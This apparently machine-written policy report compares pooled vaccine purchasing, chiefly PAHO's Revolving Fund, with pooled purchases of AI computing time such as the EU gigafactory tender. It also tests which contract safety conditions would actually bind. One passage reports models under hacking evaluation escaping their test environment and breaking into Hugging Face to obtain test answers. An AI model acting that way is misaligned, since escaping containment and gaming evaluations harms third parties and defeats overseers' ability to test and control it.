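# Binding Safety Conditions in Pooled Multinational Purchases of AI Computing Power

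## How countries buy medicines, vaccines and computing power together

In a pooled purchase, several governments buy through one contract or one agent, under common terms. Governments do this mostly for medicines and vaccines. One of the first schemes between countries dates from the late 1970s, when the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) set up a fund through which its members order vaccines together. Similar schemes now cover HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and the largest spend billions of dollars a year. In July 2026 the European Union opened a joint purchase of time on the computers that train and run AI models.

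Health pools negotiate prices, but they also reject products that fall short of common standards, and members accept the pool's terms when they order. The European purchase raises the practical question of whether a pool that buys computing power could impose safety conditions in a similar way, such as duties to test an AI model for dangerous abilities, protect a data centre against theft, or exclude certain users. The health schemes are the closest precedent.

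### Degrees of pooling

In the loosest form of pooled purchasing, governments share information about what each of them paid, to whom, and whether the goods arrived, and then buy separately. Outsiders can benefit from this openness too. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, reviewed eight schemes in *The America First Global Health Strategy and Pooled Procurement* (2026) and found that seven publish reference prices.

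Joint negotiation goes further because governments bargain as a group and settle a price or terms with the seller, though each signs and pays for its own order. Latin American and Caribbean countries have bought HIV drugs this way, agreeing on a reference price together and then contracting under their own national laws.

With central purchasing, one agent, the pool's administrator, runs the tender, signs the contract and pays the supplier on behalf of all the members. This step is important for setting conditions because a single contract then covers the whole group's purchase. Governments that only share price lists have no common contract to which they could add a condition.

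Pools also differ in who controls the administrator. *A systematic review of pooled procurement of medicines and vaccines* (Parmaksiz, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) separates pools that the buyers run themselves from pools in which an outside organisation buys for them. The Eastern Caribbean states run their own pool. Nine small islands with similar needs, a shared currency and one central bank each committed a third of their annual medicines budget to it before it started. The Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis medicines, is an outside organisation with its own secretariat and donors.

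### One order through the PAHO Revolving Fund

PAHO's fund is worth following in detail because its members pay with their own money and its rules are public. It consists of the Revolving Fund for vaccines and the newer Strategic Fund for medicines and other supplies, and PAHO put the two under one management in 2023. The steps below come from PAHO's (2025) operating manual for health ministries. Suppose a ministry needs measles vaccine for next year.

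To use the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) vaccine fund, a country's health ministry needs a line for vaccines in the national budget, an appointed manager for its immunisation programme and an operational plan covering at least five years. Each year PAHO asks the ministry for a demand plan. The ministry has six weeks to enter the types and quantities of vaccine on an online portal, where a designated official must approve them. PAHO then adds up the plans of all the members. Once the year covered by the plan has begun, ministries can correct their figures for its second half.

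**Tender.** Once it has the total, PAHO normally issues an international tender and signs long-term supply agreements with the winners. It considers price only for products that qualify. To decide which do, PAHO relies on prequalification, the World Health Organization's approval that a product and its factory meet set standards, and on national regulators that it or the World Health Organization recognises as advanced. Its staff also review a technical file covering matters such as the manufacturing site, stability studies and labelling. PAHO then compares the qualifying offers on quality, price, the supplier's past performance and how much the supplier can deliver each quarter.

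**Price estimate and purchase order.** The ministry next receives an estimate listing the product's price, freight, insurance, expected delivery time and PAHO's charge. Every member pays the same unit price whatever the size of its order, which *Insulated at home, indispensable abroad*, an article on India's health diplomacy, describes as a rule of solidarity. Sometimes PAHO attaches special terms to the estimate, which the ministry can consider and accept. By approving the estimate, the ministry agrees to the purchase and to all of PAHO's conditions and procedures. PAHO then issues a purchase order, a binding contract between itself and the supplier that neither PAHO nor the ministry can cancel. The ministry's obligations are also to PAHO, and the estimate would be a natural place for a pool to bind its members to new conditions.

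Many ministries cannot pay when they order because their treasuries release money slowly. A ministry can deposit funds in advance or, with a letter signed by its highest authority, ask for a line of credit up to an annual limit. Members fund this credit themselves through a charge on their purchases. PAHO adds 4.25% to the cost of the goods, of which 2.5 points go into a capital account and 1.75 points towards running the funds. PAHO's *Report on the Charge Assessed on the Procurement of Public Health Supplies* (2026) puts the capital of the two funds at more than $350 million in December 2025. Over 2024 and 2025, that capital supported about $700 million of orders, about 40% of everything the funds bought. These rates are from March 2026, and later that year the members adopted a resolution on "strengthening and alignment" of the funds at PAHO's *63rd Directing Council*.

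Before a vaccine ships, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) sends the buying country's health ministry the shipment's documents, including test results for each batch and, where applicable, a release certificate from the national regulator. The ministry obtains the import licence and clears customs. It must confirm arrival within 24 hours, and it has seven days to open the boxes, check quantities and batch numbers, and file a claim if something looks wrong. PAHO then decides whether the country can use the product. If the ministry or the supplier disputes that decision, PAHO may choose a laboratory to evaluate the product independently. The party that objected pays for the evaluation, and the laboratory's decision is final.

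Once the ministry confirms receipt, PAHO sends an invoice, payable in US dollars within 60 days. Any unpaid invoice counts against the ministry's credit limit and leaves less credit for other members. PAHO first responds to late payment with mild measures, mainly formal letters and meetings. A ministry that applies for new credit while it still owes old debts may have to agree to a payment plan or pay them immediately.

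PAHO normally buys only after countries have placed orders, but it has recently begun to take some risk itself. Since 2024 its members have allowed it to use up to 15% of the capital for purposes such as pre-pandemic agreements and support for manufacturers in the region. It used this permission to reserve about 2.5 million doses of yellow fever vaccine and 5 million doses of vaccines against measles before any country had ordered them, and nearly all of them had reached countries by February 2026. PAHO also waives the 2.5-point capital charge on selected products made in Latin America and the Caribbean, so even a flat fee can be used to favour some suppliers over others.

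Running the funds takes a fair number of people. *PAHO Regional Revolving Funds*, a set of slides by Cornejo, the funds' executive manager, lists separate teams for procurement, finance, legal advice, quality and market analysis, in addition to PAHO's country offices. In 2024–25 the funds spent about $32.5 million on operations and technical help, just under 2% of the $1.7 billion in shipments they handled. This was somewhat more than the administrative part of the charge brought in over that period.

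Countries do not have to buy everything through the fund. According to *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Programs in the Americas*, 32 of the 41 countries and territories in the Americas with seasonal influenza programmes get their vaccine from it. The other nine, mostly larger countries and including Brazil, Mexico, Canada and the United States, make their own or buy directly from manufacturers.

### The other health schemes

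The other standing schemes rely far more on donors. The figures here are KFF's for 2024 and cover only health products, so PAHO's total leaves out freight and insurance.

| Scheme | Who does the buying | For whom | Whose money | Spending, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAHO's funds | PAHO | 35 member states | The members' own | $732 million |
| UNICEF | Its Supply Division | Governments, UN agencies and charities in over 190 countries | Mostly donors | $3 billion |
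| Gavi | Mainly UNICEF; PAHO in the Americas | 54 eligible low- and middle-income countries, plus 19 formerly eligible | Almost all donors | $1.8 billion |
| Global Fund | Mostly its own pooled mechanism | 135 eligible countries, plus 38 formerly eligible | Almost all donors | $2.5 billion, of which $1.8 billion pooled |
| Global Drug Facility | The facility, with contracted agents | Governments and charities in over 190 countries | Donors and the buyers themselves | $350 million |

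UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, has bought supplies for other organisations since the 1960s, and vaccines make up 84% of what it buys. Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations, pays for vaccines in poorer countries. It raises the money and decides which vaccines to support, but leaves most of the purchasing to UNICEF. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives grants to countries and has run a pooled purchasing mechanism since 2007, with mosquito nets as the largest item. The Global Drug Facility, which dates from 2001, is part of the Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted body. It supplies medicines, helps with planning and has a fund for buyers who cannot pay in advance.

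The rows of the table cannot be added into a total, because the schemes buy from and for one another. Gavi funds most of UNICEF's spending. The Global Fund gets all its medicines for drug-resistant tuberculosis through the Global Drug Facility, and PAHO gets HIV drugs at prices that the Global Fund negotiated. A quality rule adopted by a funder like Gavi can therefore reach manufacturers through tenders that another organization runs.

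COVAX was the worldwide pool for COVID-19 vaccines, led by Gavi, the World Health Organization and the vaccine-research funder CEPI from 2020 until the end of 2023. Richer participants paid for their own doses, and donors paid for most of the doses for 92 poorer economies. UNICEF and PAHO bought the vaccines. An official interviewed for *The COVID-19 pandemic and access to vaccines in Latin America* called PAHO "one of the two vaccine acquisition agents" but said it had no seat in the talks with suppliers. By Gavi's count, COVAX delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies.

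The EU has two arrangements for buying medical supplies jointly. The first is the Joint Procurement Agreement, a voluntary framework based on a 2013 law on cross-border health threats, under which member states tender together. Under the second, set up for COVID-19 vaccines in June 2020, the governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate and sign contracts for all of them. The Commission used advance purchase agreements, in which part of the price was paid up front for vaccines that did not yet exist or had not been approved. The EU budget covered those first payments and the member states paid for the doses. The European Court of Auditors counted contracts worth €71 billion by November 2021, for up to 4.6 billion doses, far more than UNICEF spends in a year.

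### How researchers judge a medicine pool

Studies of pooled purchasing have judged it mostly by price. Parmaksiz and colleagues searched three databases, found 1,596 publications and narrowed these to 44 studies with real data on pools for buying medicines or vaccines. In 28 of them, containing costs was a stated reason for setting up the pool. Twenty-nine reported on prices or costs, and most of these found a decrease. Seventeen looked at the efficiency of purchasing and eleven at whether the products were available.

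Only three of the 44 studies looked at quality, the outcome closest to a safety condition. Two describe one programme run by the state government of Delhi, which inspected factories, tested batches in accredited laboratories and penalised suppliers whose medicines failed. The share of medicines failing fell from 1.45% in 2001 to 0.13% in 2009. The third study found that prices of some Chinese vaccines rose after pooling began, possibly because the new system required higher standards, though the study also mentions other causes. Neither case is a pool of countries. Only six of the studies concern pools between countries, and eight more concern global ones.

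The review's main result is a list of what pools seem to need. Buyers must be able to forecast their demand, have money on time, and have laws that allow joint purchasing. The administrator needs its own funds and expertise, and enough independence to resist pressure and bribery. Sellers want a large enough market and prompt payment. The list is sensible, but Parmaksiz and colleagues warn that most of the published cases are successes and that they could not grade the quality of the studies. A feature shared by nearly every surviving pool may have been just as common among pools that failed, so the list works better as a checklist than as a recipe.

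A pool's administrator needs its own budget. Parmaksiz and colleagues found five sources for it: per-order fees from buyers or from suppliers, membership fees from buyers or from suppliers, and donations. Fees vary a lot. When researchers studied the Eastern Caribbean pool in the 1990s, it added 15% to each order, several times PAHO's charge. Checking whether sellers and users keep to a condition also costs money, which the fee would have to cover.

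### What a compute pool can buy

Developers train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. This capacity is usually called "compute". A group of governments that wants more of it can buy three different things.

A purchasing pool can buy chips. This is the option most like buying vaccines, because the pool places one large order with a manufacturer and divides it among its members. To use the chips, each member then has to find a building, a great deal of electricity, cooling, networking equipment and people who know how to run it all. Each member also owns its chips outright and can move or resell them.

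A group of countries can buy a data centre, or a share in one. The EU and European governments already do something like this through EuroHPC, a joint body that acquires supercomputers for research. The EU and German governments split the cost of one, JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany. Owners can decide who uses the machine and on what terms, but they also take on the risks of construction, and the chips lose much of their value within a few years.

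A purchasing pool can also buy access time, which is a share of a data centre's capacity over a set period. The operator keeps and runs the hardware, and the members receive hours of use. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A member that buys the use of 1,000 H100-equivalents for a year gets 8.76 million chip-hours. Unused hours are lost, so the member cannot stockpile them as a health ministry stockpiles vaccine. A ministry can also check a vaccine delivery within a week, whereas access time is delivered hour by hour for the length of the contract, on premises that belong to somebody else. In 2026 the EU chose access time, to be supplied by large data centres built by private consortia, which it calls AI gigafactories.

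Whichever of these a pool buys, the chips come from a handful of companies. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, and AMD, Google and Amazon design others. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these designs, and for the most advanced work it uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative. Vaccine markets are concentrated too, but PAHO can usually run a tender, while a buyer of top-end AI chips has few bidders to invite.

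Computing capacity is just as concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 systems and found that, as of March 2025, about 75% of their computing power was in the United States and about 15% in China, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. Companies owned about 80% of the total, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. The exact shares are uncertain because many operators publish nothing, so the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, and companies have built a great deal since. But the gap between the United States and Europe is too wide for the missing data to close easily. European governments that pool their money are buying something scarce at home, and even a data centre in Europe will most likely run on American-designed chips.

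## What makes a safety condition binding, and the argument for attaching one to compute

Governments often use purchases to pursue aims beyond getting the goods. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, writes that military procurement of AI is one way states carry out their policy commitments and legal obligations. A pool of governments could likewise try to advance AI safety through its purchases of computing power. The result would depend heavily on the contract's wording, because many contracts mention safety without obliging anyone to do anything.

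### Four tests

A condition is binding if it passes four tests. It is specific enough that both sides can tell in advance what would break it. Someone other than the party it binds can check compliance. Breaking it brings a penalty. The party it binds cannot waive it.

PAHO's invoice rule passes all four tests. The sum and the deadline are clear, PAHO can see whether the money has arrived, a late payer has less credit, and no ministry can grant itself more time.

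Checking whether a condition has been met is harder with AI, and how well this can be done depends on the buyer as well as the wording. Sanchez-Graells's *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* discusses a UN working group's finding that governments know less about AI than the companies selling it, and that their buyers have little time to question vendors' claims. It concludes that a state without enough expertise of its own cannot effectively regulate how its public sector buys or uses AI. An administrator with no laboratory or technical staff may therefore be unable to check a term that a good laboratory could. Pooling helps because members can share the cost of one competent team.

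An award criterion is weaker than a binding condition because it only helps to decide who wins the contract. A bidder with good security earns extra points, but a bidder with poor security can still win by offering a lower price. The European Commission's draft Cloud and AI Development Act, from June 2026, would have public bodies weigh criteria other than price when they buy cloud and AI services. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the draft as a small step that may not change what governments buy. By contrast, suppliers must meet PAHO's quality rules for vaccines to compete at all. A promise that helped a bidder win can become binding later if the buyer copies it into the contract and attaches a penalty.

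Voluntary pledges fail for other reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how sixteen AI companies promised to publish their policies on which precautions they would take at which levels of risk. Anyone can check whether a company has published its policy, but the company writes the policy, can rewrite it, and faces little beyond embarrassment if it ignores it.

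General law is binding, but it applies whether or not a pool exists. A developer that sells a powerful model in the EU has duties under the EU's AI Act wherever it rented its chips, so a contract clause requiring it to obey the Act adds no new duty. The clause can add a remedy, because the buyer may end the contract without waiting for a regulator. A pool adds more where it requires something the law leaves out, or where some of its members have no such law.

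### Two invented clauses

Suppose a pool has bought access time, and its contract with the data-centre operator includes this clause:

> A user that has used more than 7 million H100-equivalent hours of the pool's capacity to train a model may not release the model until a laboratory on the administrator's list has run the tests in Annex B and sent the results to the administrator. If a user releases the model earlier, the operator must suspend the user's access within 24 hours, for at least six months. An operator that fails to do so must repay double the fees for that user's capacity. Only the administrator may grant an exemption, and it must publish its reasons.

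The threshold comes from a rough calculation. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Seven million H100-hours therefore yield about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". A member with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need almost ten months of continuous use to reach that level. Belfield treats 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and a threshold based on that figure would allow ten times as many hours.

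This release clause passes the four tests. The operator already meters hours to bill for them, so nobody has to judge whether a run counts as large. The administrator can see a public release and ask the laboratory for the results. Losing access for six months hurts a developer, and neither the user nor the operator can grant an exemption. If the operator could, the clause would hardly bind the operator, because it loses a paying customer every time it enforces the rule.

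The clause is binding, but it has gaps. It requires the user to have the model tested but doesn't stop them from releasing it if it does badly. A developer could also stay under seven million hours by doing a third of the training on other computers or by starting from a model that somebody else trained and published.

Now suppose the contract contains this clause instead:

> The operator shall promote the responsible development of AI on its premises, in line with international best practice, and shall take appropriate measures where it considers a risk to be unacceptable.

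This wording fails every test. A developer could train a very large model without running any safety tests, and lawyers could still argue over whether that was irresponsible. Nobody is assigned to check compliance, and a breach carries no penalty. The operator also decides which risks are unacceptable, so it can always excuse itself. Adding a large fine would change little, since the pool would struggle to prove a breach. The wording might still help an operator that wants a reason to turn a customer away.

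### Whom a condition can bind

Four kinds of party take part in a pooled purchase, and a condition can fall on any of them.

| Party | Example from medicines | Possible example from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The factory must have prequalification | The data-centre operator must protect stored models against theft |
| Member | The ministry must pay within 60 days | The government may not resell its hours outside the pool |
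| End user | The clinic may not sell donated medicine | The developer must have a model tested before release |
| Administrator | PAHO must charge every member the same price | The administrator must publish every exemption it grants |

Sellers and members are the easiest to bind, because both have agreed terms with the administrator. The end user usually signs nothing with the pool, so the condition has to reach it through the member that gives it computing time or the operator whose machines it uses. The release clause works through the operator. It restricts what the user may do, but the pool's leverage comes from the operator's duty to suspend the user and the money the operator loses if it doesn't.

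The administrator also needs oversight, because it can weaken every other condition by granting exemptions. This is difficult when the buyers run the pool themselves, because the members that vote on exemptions are also the ones that want them. Brookings proposes that a coalition of middle powers approve major allocations by a supermajority, so that no single member could dominate or hold out. A pool could use the same rule for exemptions and exclude the member concerned from the vote.

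### A vaccine is a product, and computing power is an input

A contaminated vaccine is already dangerous when it is bought, so inspections and batch tests can catch it before anyone is injected. Chips differ from vaccines because their danger depends on how they are used. The same thousand chips can model proteins, run a hospital's booking system or train a model that helps someone attack a power grid, and no test on the chips will show which of these will happen.

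A pool therefore cannot settle the question of safety on delivery. Belfield notes that people often learn what an AI system can do only after it has been trained, or even after release. Regulators have responded by using the amount of computing as a proxy for danger, as the release clause does. This proxy is crude because it measures how much work went into a model and is a poor guide to what the model does.

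Harm can also occur before there is a finished product to test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*). A rule that applies only on release would not have prevented this. The harm came during the kind of testing that an evaluation condition would require, so a pool that requires tests should also set security conditions for the places where they are run.

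Security conditions are much closer to the vaccine case. Inspectors can examine a data centre before the pool signs, roughly as they examine a vaccine factory, and what the users do hardly matters.

A buyer of access time has more control than a buyer of vaccine in one respect, because the operator can stop delivering hours when a user breaks a rule, whereas nobody can take back a dose. Belfield argues that even countries that own their chips stay dependent on the seller, because new generations come so quickly that old chips soon fall behind. Belfield considers enriched uranium, which is also hard to make, a better comparison. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states may not export nuclear material to countries that fail to meet international safeguards. That is probably a better precedent for use conditions than anything in medicine, but it is imperfect because inspectors can weigh uranium,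 while a trained model is a file that someone can copy. Cutting off a developer's access does not affect a model it has already finished and moved elsewhere.

### The argument in six premises

The case for attaching a binding safety condition to pooled compute rests on six premises.

1. The pool has bargaining power, so sellers accept terms that they would refuse to one small country. Its rivals for chips are very rich: Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.
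2. A checkable standard exists. Vaccines have prequalification, and tests for dangerous AI abilities are much younger.
3. The pool can limit what people use the compute for and can observe whether they keep to the limits. Operators can count hours far more easily than they can tell what a job is for.
4. Someone penalises breaches, heavily enough that a breach does not pay. PAHO's first response to late payment is mild.
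5. Members and users cannot easily go elsewhere. Several larger countries already get their influenza vaccine outside PAHO's fund.
6. The pool is free to set its own terms. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off foreign users of its strongest models, and it lifted the order on 1 July.

If all six premises hold, a pool can make safety a condition of the computing power it buys. Some conditions need fewer premises. A rule that the data centre must guard against theft does not need the third, because the pool need not know what anyone uses the machines for, whereas a ban on certain uses depends on it completely. An evaluation condition depends most on the existence of good tests. A weak premise may therefore rule out some conditions but not others.

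The premises also affect one another. A seller that accepts strict terms will want something in return, probably a higher price, so each condition uses up some of the pool's bargaining power. If the terms drive members away, the pool's order shrinks and it loses more bargaining power. Users' outside options matter just as much. If the pool supplies only a tenth of a developer's computing, the developer can do its riskiest work on the other nine-tenths.

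### Who proposes pooling compute

Most proposals to pool computing power are mainly about independence from the United States and China, with safety second. The most detailed, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), proposes that "AI bridge powers" combine their computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models, those at or near the state of the art. Bridge powers are countries with real strengths in AI but too little scale to compete alone.

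The economic case for sharing the cost of training is that it is fixed. A companion post, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book, and using the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many countries use the result, so sharing it saves a lot. The cost of use grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the chip cluster behind it from $3 billion to almost $21 billion, though they advise caution about these figures. They also hoped to use five European gigafactories by 2027, but the first are now unlikely to operate before about mid-2028.

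Their proposal treats safety as a strategic goal and as a way to attract researchers who dislike how the big companies work. A commitment to "responsible AI development" would fail the same tests as the second invented clause. It may not need to pass them, because the partnership would train the models itself and its members could decide how. A buyer, by contrast, needs contract terms because somebody else does the work.

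Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (August 2026) take this argument further. They argue that access to a foreign model gives a country no influence over how the developer trains and tests it, which is where they think safety comes from. They admit that a partnership would not be "safety-leaning by default" and would only give its members the chance to choose differently. They also expect newer techniques to let data centres in several countries work on one training run, though nobody has yet shown this at the scale of the largest models. That would make pooling easier, but it would also make the release clause harder to apply, because several operators would have to add up their hours.

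Other writers also rely on joint ownership. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, propose that a small coalition jointly own computing power, data, models and evaluation. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes much further, favouring one international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence. All such plans face financial and political obstacles. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, thinks that a frontier project run by middle powers would need government funding and a committed bloc able to resist American pressure, including on trade and security.

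*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues for Think7, the think tanks that advise the G7, proposes that the G7 set up a shared computing cluster for public-interest research. Separately, it proposes common guidelines for purchasing AI systems, with minimum standards for transparency, for how easily outsiders can audit a system, and for moving data between suppliers. Those guidelines are close to a pooled safety condition, but they apply to finished AI systems. The binding terms it proposes for compute are meant to guarantee the buyers' access.

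The Brookings proposal comes closest in form to a binding condition. Governments would commit a set share of their purchases in chosen categories for a set period, and access to subsidised compute would depend on continued contributions. Members could not divert shared assets or accept deals that undermine the coalition's security. Brookings also suggests buying advanced chips jointly and holding reserves of them. These terms cover who controls a system and under which country's law, but include no duty to test models.

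Belfield proposes the strongest safety conditions, but the supplying states would impose them. Countries that make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them would sell large quantities only to states that meet international safeguards on AI development. Belfield also proposes a joint project, led by the United States, in which allies would promise to buy the next generation of chips in advance, a method best known from vaccines. The project would have to protect its data centre against spies from other states, and it could test its models before, during and after training. In Belfield's own judgement, this project ranks first against private and purely national ones on five of seven qualities, including safety, and last on feasibility. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, proposed a looser version in *The Compute Coalition*. Members would get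 better access to chips and a stake in shared standards, for example on data-centre security.

None of the five main proposals (Abecassis and colleagues, Bioni and colleagues, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, Brookings, and Belfield) has a group of buyers write model testing into a contract for computing time. Such a contract would combine the purchasing commitments in Brookings with the safeguards in Belfield, but the buyers would set the safeguards instead of the seller.

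### Two objections in principle

Imposing safety conditions might be a mistake even if a pool could do it. Conditions add the expense of tests, inspections and staff to read the results, and users lose time waiting. Belfield expects such costs to be small next to the cost of a frontier model, which is plausible for a company spending billions but less so for a university team in a small country. A high threshold like the one in the release clause would spare that team the tests, but the team would still pay for a secure data centre through the hourly price. Belfield cites five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and reports that in 2024 no AI company met even the third. The top levels could mean vetting employees' finances and private lives and making them work in windowless rooms. A pool that insisted on those levels might find no seller.

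Bioni and colleagues would set their purchasing guidelines at a level that developing economies can meet, so that the rules do not concentrate AI even further. This would let those economies join, but the least prepared member could end up determining how strict the rules are. Richer members could instead pay for poorer ones to comply, which would make the pool more expensive for the richer members.

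Conditions can also be paternalistic. Officials in rich countries would be telling poorer governments what they may do with computing time they have paid for. Belfield acknowledges a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it sets up an "unfair divide" between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He expects chip importers such as Saudi Arabia to resent the same treatment. Belfield replies that export controls already shut some countries out and an agreement would at least give them a way back in, but this is persuasive only if the controls would exist anyway.

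Some conditions are easier to defend against the charge of paternalism. A test that protects the buyer from a bad product may be welcome. According to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, officials in low- and middle-income countries worry about how to judge the AI products that companies offer them. A shared testing team would help them, much as prequalification helps a ministry with no vaccine laboratory. A ban on building hacking tools protects other people from the user, so it isn't paternalistic, but it still matters who wrote the ban.

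Governments join by consent, which would normally answer that question. But the argument for binding conditions also depends on members having few alternatives, and a government with no other source of computing power has not consented very freely. The objection is strongest where poorer members have no vote on the conditions or richer members can exempt themselves.

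## The European joint purchase of AI computing time

Most plans for pooling computing power have not been carried out, but the EU has a law, a budget and an open tender. In July 2026 EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing body, invited companies to build AI gigafactories. The EU and national governments will buy a share of the computing time. The tender sets conditions on who may control these data centres, where their data may go and who may use them. Its specifications do not require AI models to be tested for dangerous abilities.

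### What the governments are buying

The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which took effect on 20 January 2026 and added an Article 12b on gigafactories to EuroHPC's founding rules. A consortium of companies finances, builds and runs each gigafactory, and EuroHPC administers the pool. Independent experts assess the bids, then EuroHPC's Governing Board, which includes the European Commission, 38 states and three private members, makes the final choice. A government that wants a gigafactory on its territory must commit money to it, and other governments may buy time from the winners on the same terms.

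Article 12b allowed EuroHPC either to finance part of the machine and own that part for at least five years, or to commit to buying access time for at least five years. In a Q&A from before the tender, EuroHPC still planned to let bidders choose between the two, but the July tender offers only the purchase of time. EuroHPC will therefore own none of the machines, which makes the wording of the conditions more important.

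EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) split the purchase into two lots.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Winning consortia | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity at the start (phase 1) | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum capacity after expansion (phase 2) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
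| National money per project | At least as much as the EU's | At least as much as the EU's |

The number of actual chips can be much smaller than the number of H100 equivalents. EuroHPC counts one Nvidia Rubin chip as about 7.3 H100s, so about 3,400 Rubin chips would meet the starting minimum for Lot 1.

The EU's payment to a project cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. Equipment here includes chips, storage, networking, software and machine cooling, but not the building or running costs. To receive the full phase 1 payment, a Lot 1 consortium has to spend at least €588 million on equipment for €100 million, and a Lot 2 consortium about €1.18 billion for €200 million. With the matching national money, public buyers can cover about a third of the equipment cost. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion, so the governments will be minority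 customers, which limits what they can demand.

The EU could spend €5 billion across the seven projects, and the states at least as much again. Only €1 billion of the EU's money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to get its data centre running. The governments pay nothing until the site has passed a technical audit, and then they pay for five years. According to EuroHPC JU's preliminary slides for industry, *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), operators will claim payment each quarter for services they have delivered. This is safer for the buyer than the advance payments in the EU's COVID-19 vaccine contracts.

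EuroHPC sorts the services the governments are buying into three layers. Layer 1 is managed access to the machines for expert users. Layer 2 adds ready-made software for building and training models. Layer 3 is finished models and other services for public administrations and small firms that have no AI developers. In the first contracts, Layer 3 accounts for half of the purchased time in Lot 1 and 40% in Lot 2.

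### Late money and late bids

Article 12b required each host government to promise its money before the tender opened. EuroHPC applied this loosely, telling companies in June that the national promises would be indicative at first and become binding six weeks before bids were due.

EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November for both lots. It later extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), a web page updated on 5 November. Lot 2 bids were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC also discarded every draft and bid already in its system, so bidders had to enter them again.

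EuroHPC treats the bids as confidential and will disclose nothing about the award until it has written to the bidders. In its June slides, it allowed about seven weeks for evaluation, so the Lot 2 decision would come in late January 2027 at the earliest. If the contracts follow soon afterwards, the large gigafactories will have to be running by about late summer 2028.

In effect, the members of this pool gave themselves more time to meet their own rule. But EuroHPC still cannot award a contract to a project unless the host government has firmly committed money for phase 1, however well the project scores. This condition passes all four tests: it is specific, EuroHPC can check it, a project that fails it gets no contract, and the host government cannot waive it.

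### What better security is worth to a bidder

EuroHPC rejects bids that miss its minimum requirements and scores the rest. Many of the safeguards are both required and scored. For example, the operator must have some form of user screening for the whole contract, but EuroHPC judges it mainly by awarding more points for better screening.

Bidders gain few points for exceeding the minimum on quality of service, cybersecurity and trustworthiness, which are scored together as one criterion. The final score has 100 points, of which 50 are for quality, 25 for scale and services, and 25 for price. The criterion is worth 15 of the 100 technical points, which make up 40% of the quality score, so it contributes at most 15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3 points to the final score. A bidder needs at least 9 of the 15 to stay in the competition, so going from a bare pass to full marks adds only 1.2 points to the final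 score.

The cheapest bidder gets all 25 points for price, and the others get proportionally fewer. A bidder that charges 5% more than the cheapest loses about 1.2 points. If excellent security raised the price of the cheapest bid by more than about 5%, the bidder would score higher with adequate security. A bidder can also earn up to 12.5 points for having more chips. The scoring therefore gives bidders little reason to exceed the minimum security requirements, so most of the protection has to come from those requirements.

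### What happens if an operator breaks the rules

EuroHPC will sign a Framework Contract with each consortium, setting out the rights and duties in detail. The specifications themselves contain few penalties. If an owner from an ineligible country takes control of a contractor, EuroHPC may have to end the contract. A bidder that makes false declarations risks a fine or exclusion. In its earlier answers, EuroHPC also wrote that a consortium that failed to complete the agreed project would probably face penalty clauses or lose the contract.

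EuroHPC has drafted such clauses before. Its draft hosting agreement for mid-sized supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2022) has articles on non-compliance, termination and liquidated damages, which are sums, fixed in advance, that a party owes for a breach.

Paying by the quarter gives the governments some protection, because an operator that delivers no computing hours earns nothing. It helps less if the operator delivers all the hours but is careless about its users.

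The strongest leverage probably comes from phase 2, which carries four-fifths of the EU's money. EuroHPC makes that money conditional on the consortium meeting its contractual obligations. A Lot 2 operator that neglected its duties could lose up to €800 million from the EU, plus the matching national money. The threat of losing this funding is weaker if operators doubt that the next EU budget will provide it, and it ends once the phase 2 contracts are signed.

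### Ownership and data

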